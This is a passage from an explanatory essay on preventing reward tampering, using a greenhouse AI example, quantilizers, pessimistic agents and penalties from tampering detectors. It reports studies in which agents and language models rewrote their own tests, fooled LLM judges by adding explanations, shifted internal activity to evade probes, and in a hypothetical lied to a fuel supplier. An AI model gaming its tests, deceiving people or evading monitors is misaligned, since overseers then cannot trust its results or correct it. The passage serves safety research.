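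The formula is also hard to compute. It combines a world in which the AI sent the articles with the wants of a grower who never received them, and no experiment can produce both at once. The designer generally has to rely on a causal model of how the grower's wants develop, except for effects within a single time step.

The objective gives no credit for honest persuasion either. If the grower's beliefs are delicate and the crop really does grow better at 15 °C, the AI gets no credit for explaining this. The fuel supplier is a worse problem, because an honest order and an invented emergency both work through what the supplier believes. If the designer treats those beliefs as delicate, the AI has no reason to order fuel, but if the designer doesn't, the AI gets full credit for fuel it obtains by lying.

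### Picking from the best ordinary actions

A *quantilizer*, which Taylor proposed in 2015, does not require anyone to list the routes. It starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those human growers take, and ranks them by expected score. It then picks one at random from the top fraction q, whereas a maximiser would pick the action with the highest expected score.

If ordinary growers take an action with probability P, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most P/q, because it keeps a share q of the distribution and scales that share up to 100%. If 1 in 100,000 ordinary actions is tampering and q is 1%, at most 1 in 1,000 of the quantilizer's actions is tampering. The true rate is probably close to this limit, since tampering tends to score well enough to fall within the best 1%.

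A smaller q gives better results on the task and more tampering. The last column assumes one independent choice a day.

| q | Highest rate of tampering | Chance of tampering at least once in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 63% |

The limit weakens much faster when tampering takes several innocent steps. Imagine that growers buy a small heater on 1% of days, run a cable to the thermometer's post on 1%, and leave equipment on the shelf there on 1%. If these are independent, a grower does all three on three given days about once in a million times. A quantilizer with q at 1% could choose the right step every day, because each step just fits into its best 1%. Its limit for the whole plan is a million times the ordinary rate, or 100%. For a plan with k steps, the factor is

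(1/q)^k

The designer can avoid this by having the AI choose a plan for the whole season at once. The factor is then 1/q again, and the three-step plan has a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. But the AI now makes one choice among ordinary seasons instead of a hundred choices among ordinary days, so it gains much less from its ability to plan.

In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues object that it is hard to set the right distribution and to decide how good is good enough. The rate of tampering among ordinary actions is also hard to establish. To be 95% sure that it is at most 1 in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 actions and find no tampering. A quantilizer is also unlikely to find a heating method that growers hardly ever use, however well it would work.

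### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that acts cautiously in unfamiliar situations. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps just enough of the most probable ones for their combined probability to exceed a threshold β. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

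Suppose an AI does not know whether its reward follows the log or the air, and gives the log model a probability of 90% and the air model 10%. Heating earns 0.85 under both. Warming the thermometer earns 0.99 if the reward follows the log and nothing if it follows the air. The expected reward from warming the thermometer is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, which is more than heating earns, so an ordinary agent tampers. An agent with β at 95% keeps both models and judges each action by the model in which it earns less. Tampering earns nothing under the air model, so the agent heats. With β at 80%, it would keep only the log model and tamper.

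Since such an agent avoids experiments, it can hand a decision to a mentor when the mentor might do better. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its requests for help become vanishingly rare. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as high as the designer likes, never cause an event that has not happened before. The designer does not have to specify the event, but it must belong to a class of limited complexity that the designer chose beforehand.

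The guarantee no longer holds once the AI has seen a precedent. Suppose a visitor leaves a lamp beside the thermometer and the AI gets the maximum score while the greenhouse is cold. The air model then loses almost all its probability, and the AI may drop it and start using lamps itself.

The theorem applies equally to harmful and useful novelties, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid the harmful ones may also leave the useful ones to its mentor. Earlier work found that maximising reward in the worst possible case did more harm than good, which is one reason to make β adjustable. The exact agent also cannot be computed in general, and Cohen and Hutter can only hope that practical approximations would keep its caution.

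### Penalising the tampering that someone detects

All these methods try to make tampering unattractive without having to recognise it. Developers can instead build a detector and take away reward in training whenever it reports tampering. This adds another path to the diagram:

- action → what the detector observes → penalty → reward

The grower wants the penalty to depend on whether the AI tampered, but it depends on what the detector reports. The detector is therefore part of the measurement channel, and the AI can avoid the penalty by not tampering or by tampering in a way the detector misses. For example, a camera set up to detect lamps near the thermometer would miss a hot-water pipe.

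Uesato and colleagues saw this in their apple game. They trained a detector that stopped 98% of episodes in tests on an ordinary agent that tampered. Then they trained a new agent with the detector's output as a penalty. The new agent tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% without a detector, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without being stopped. It had learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time.

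In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied reward hacking in Qwen3-4B, a language model that could rewrite its own tests, like the models of Wu and Tang. One penalty was based on a probe of the model's internal activity, and another on a larger language model that judged its answers. With either penalty, the model still ended up tampering with its tests in most training runs.

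The model learned to get past each detector. When it was trained against the judge, the share of tampering answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features made the judge more likely to miss the tampering. When it was trained against the probe, the model first used forms of tampering that the probe already misclassified. Later its internal activity changed so that the probe gave tampering a lower score, even though the probe's only feedback to the model was penalties.

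The researchers also simulated detectors that made random mistakes. Even at 70% or 90% accuracy, these did as well as the real detectors or better, because the model could not learn a pattern in their errors. At 90% accuracy, the penalty made cheating worth less than an honest attempt. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points and the penalty was 3, so cheating earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25, even after some wrongful penalties. With the same rewards and penalty, cheating becomes the better choice if accuracy falls below about 83%. A real detector can start above that level and drop below it as the model learns its weaknesses.

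A heavier penalty suppressed more tampering but also increased the model's incentive to evade the detector. With the heaviest graduated penalty, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. A light penalty did not stop the tampering at all. Discarding suspicious answers from training, with no penalty, prevented the change in internal activity under the probe, but the model still found cheats that the probe missed. Without any detector, 60% of runs on easy problems ended in tampering, compared with all runs on hard ones.

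Better combinations of these measures worked well in some cases. In a task where the model wrote biographies and received more reward for inventing facts, a stronger judge with a lower threshold cut the rate of answers with invented facts by 86 percentage points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance.

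Wu and Tang had more success when they reduced the reward for answers that scored high on the "shortcut" direction they had found in the model's internal activity. Tampering fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of answers in Phi-4-mini-instruct and from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Penalties from an outside judge reduced it to 31.6% and 23.6%, respectively. The share of test problems that Phi solved honestly rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, close to the 15.2% of a model that had never been able to rewrite the tests. Wu and Tang describe the score as coming from the end of the prompt, which is the same for all attempts at a problem, so it is unclear how the score could differ between those attempts.

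In their work on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak detector to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They expect short-horizon training to reduce this danger, because an agent gains from disguising a step only if the disguise makes the step look more useful to its overseer.

Uesato and colleagues suggest keeping a detector out of training and using it only to decide whether a finished system goes into service. Its reports then don't directly reinforce any behavior. But a grower who trains one version after another until one passes is still selecting for systems that the detector fails to catch. A detector can also lose accuracy without taking part in training. When Wong and colleagues trained models against one judge, three other judges also became 30% to 34% less accurate on the models' answers. A final check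 on the greenhouse AI would be harder to fool if the grower brought in a thermometer unannounced and measured the air directly.
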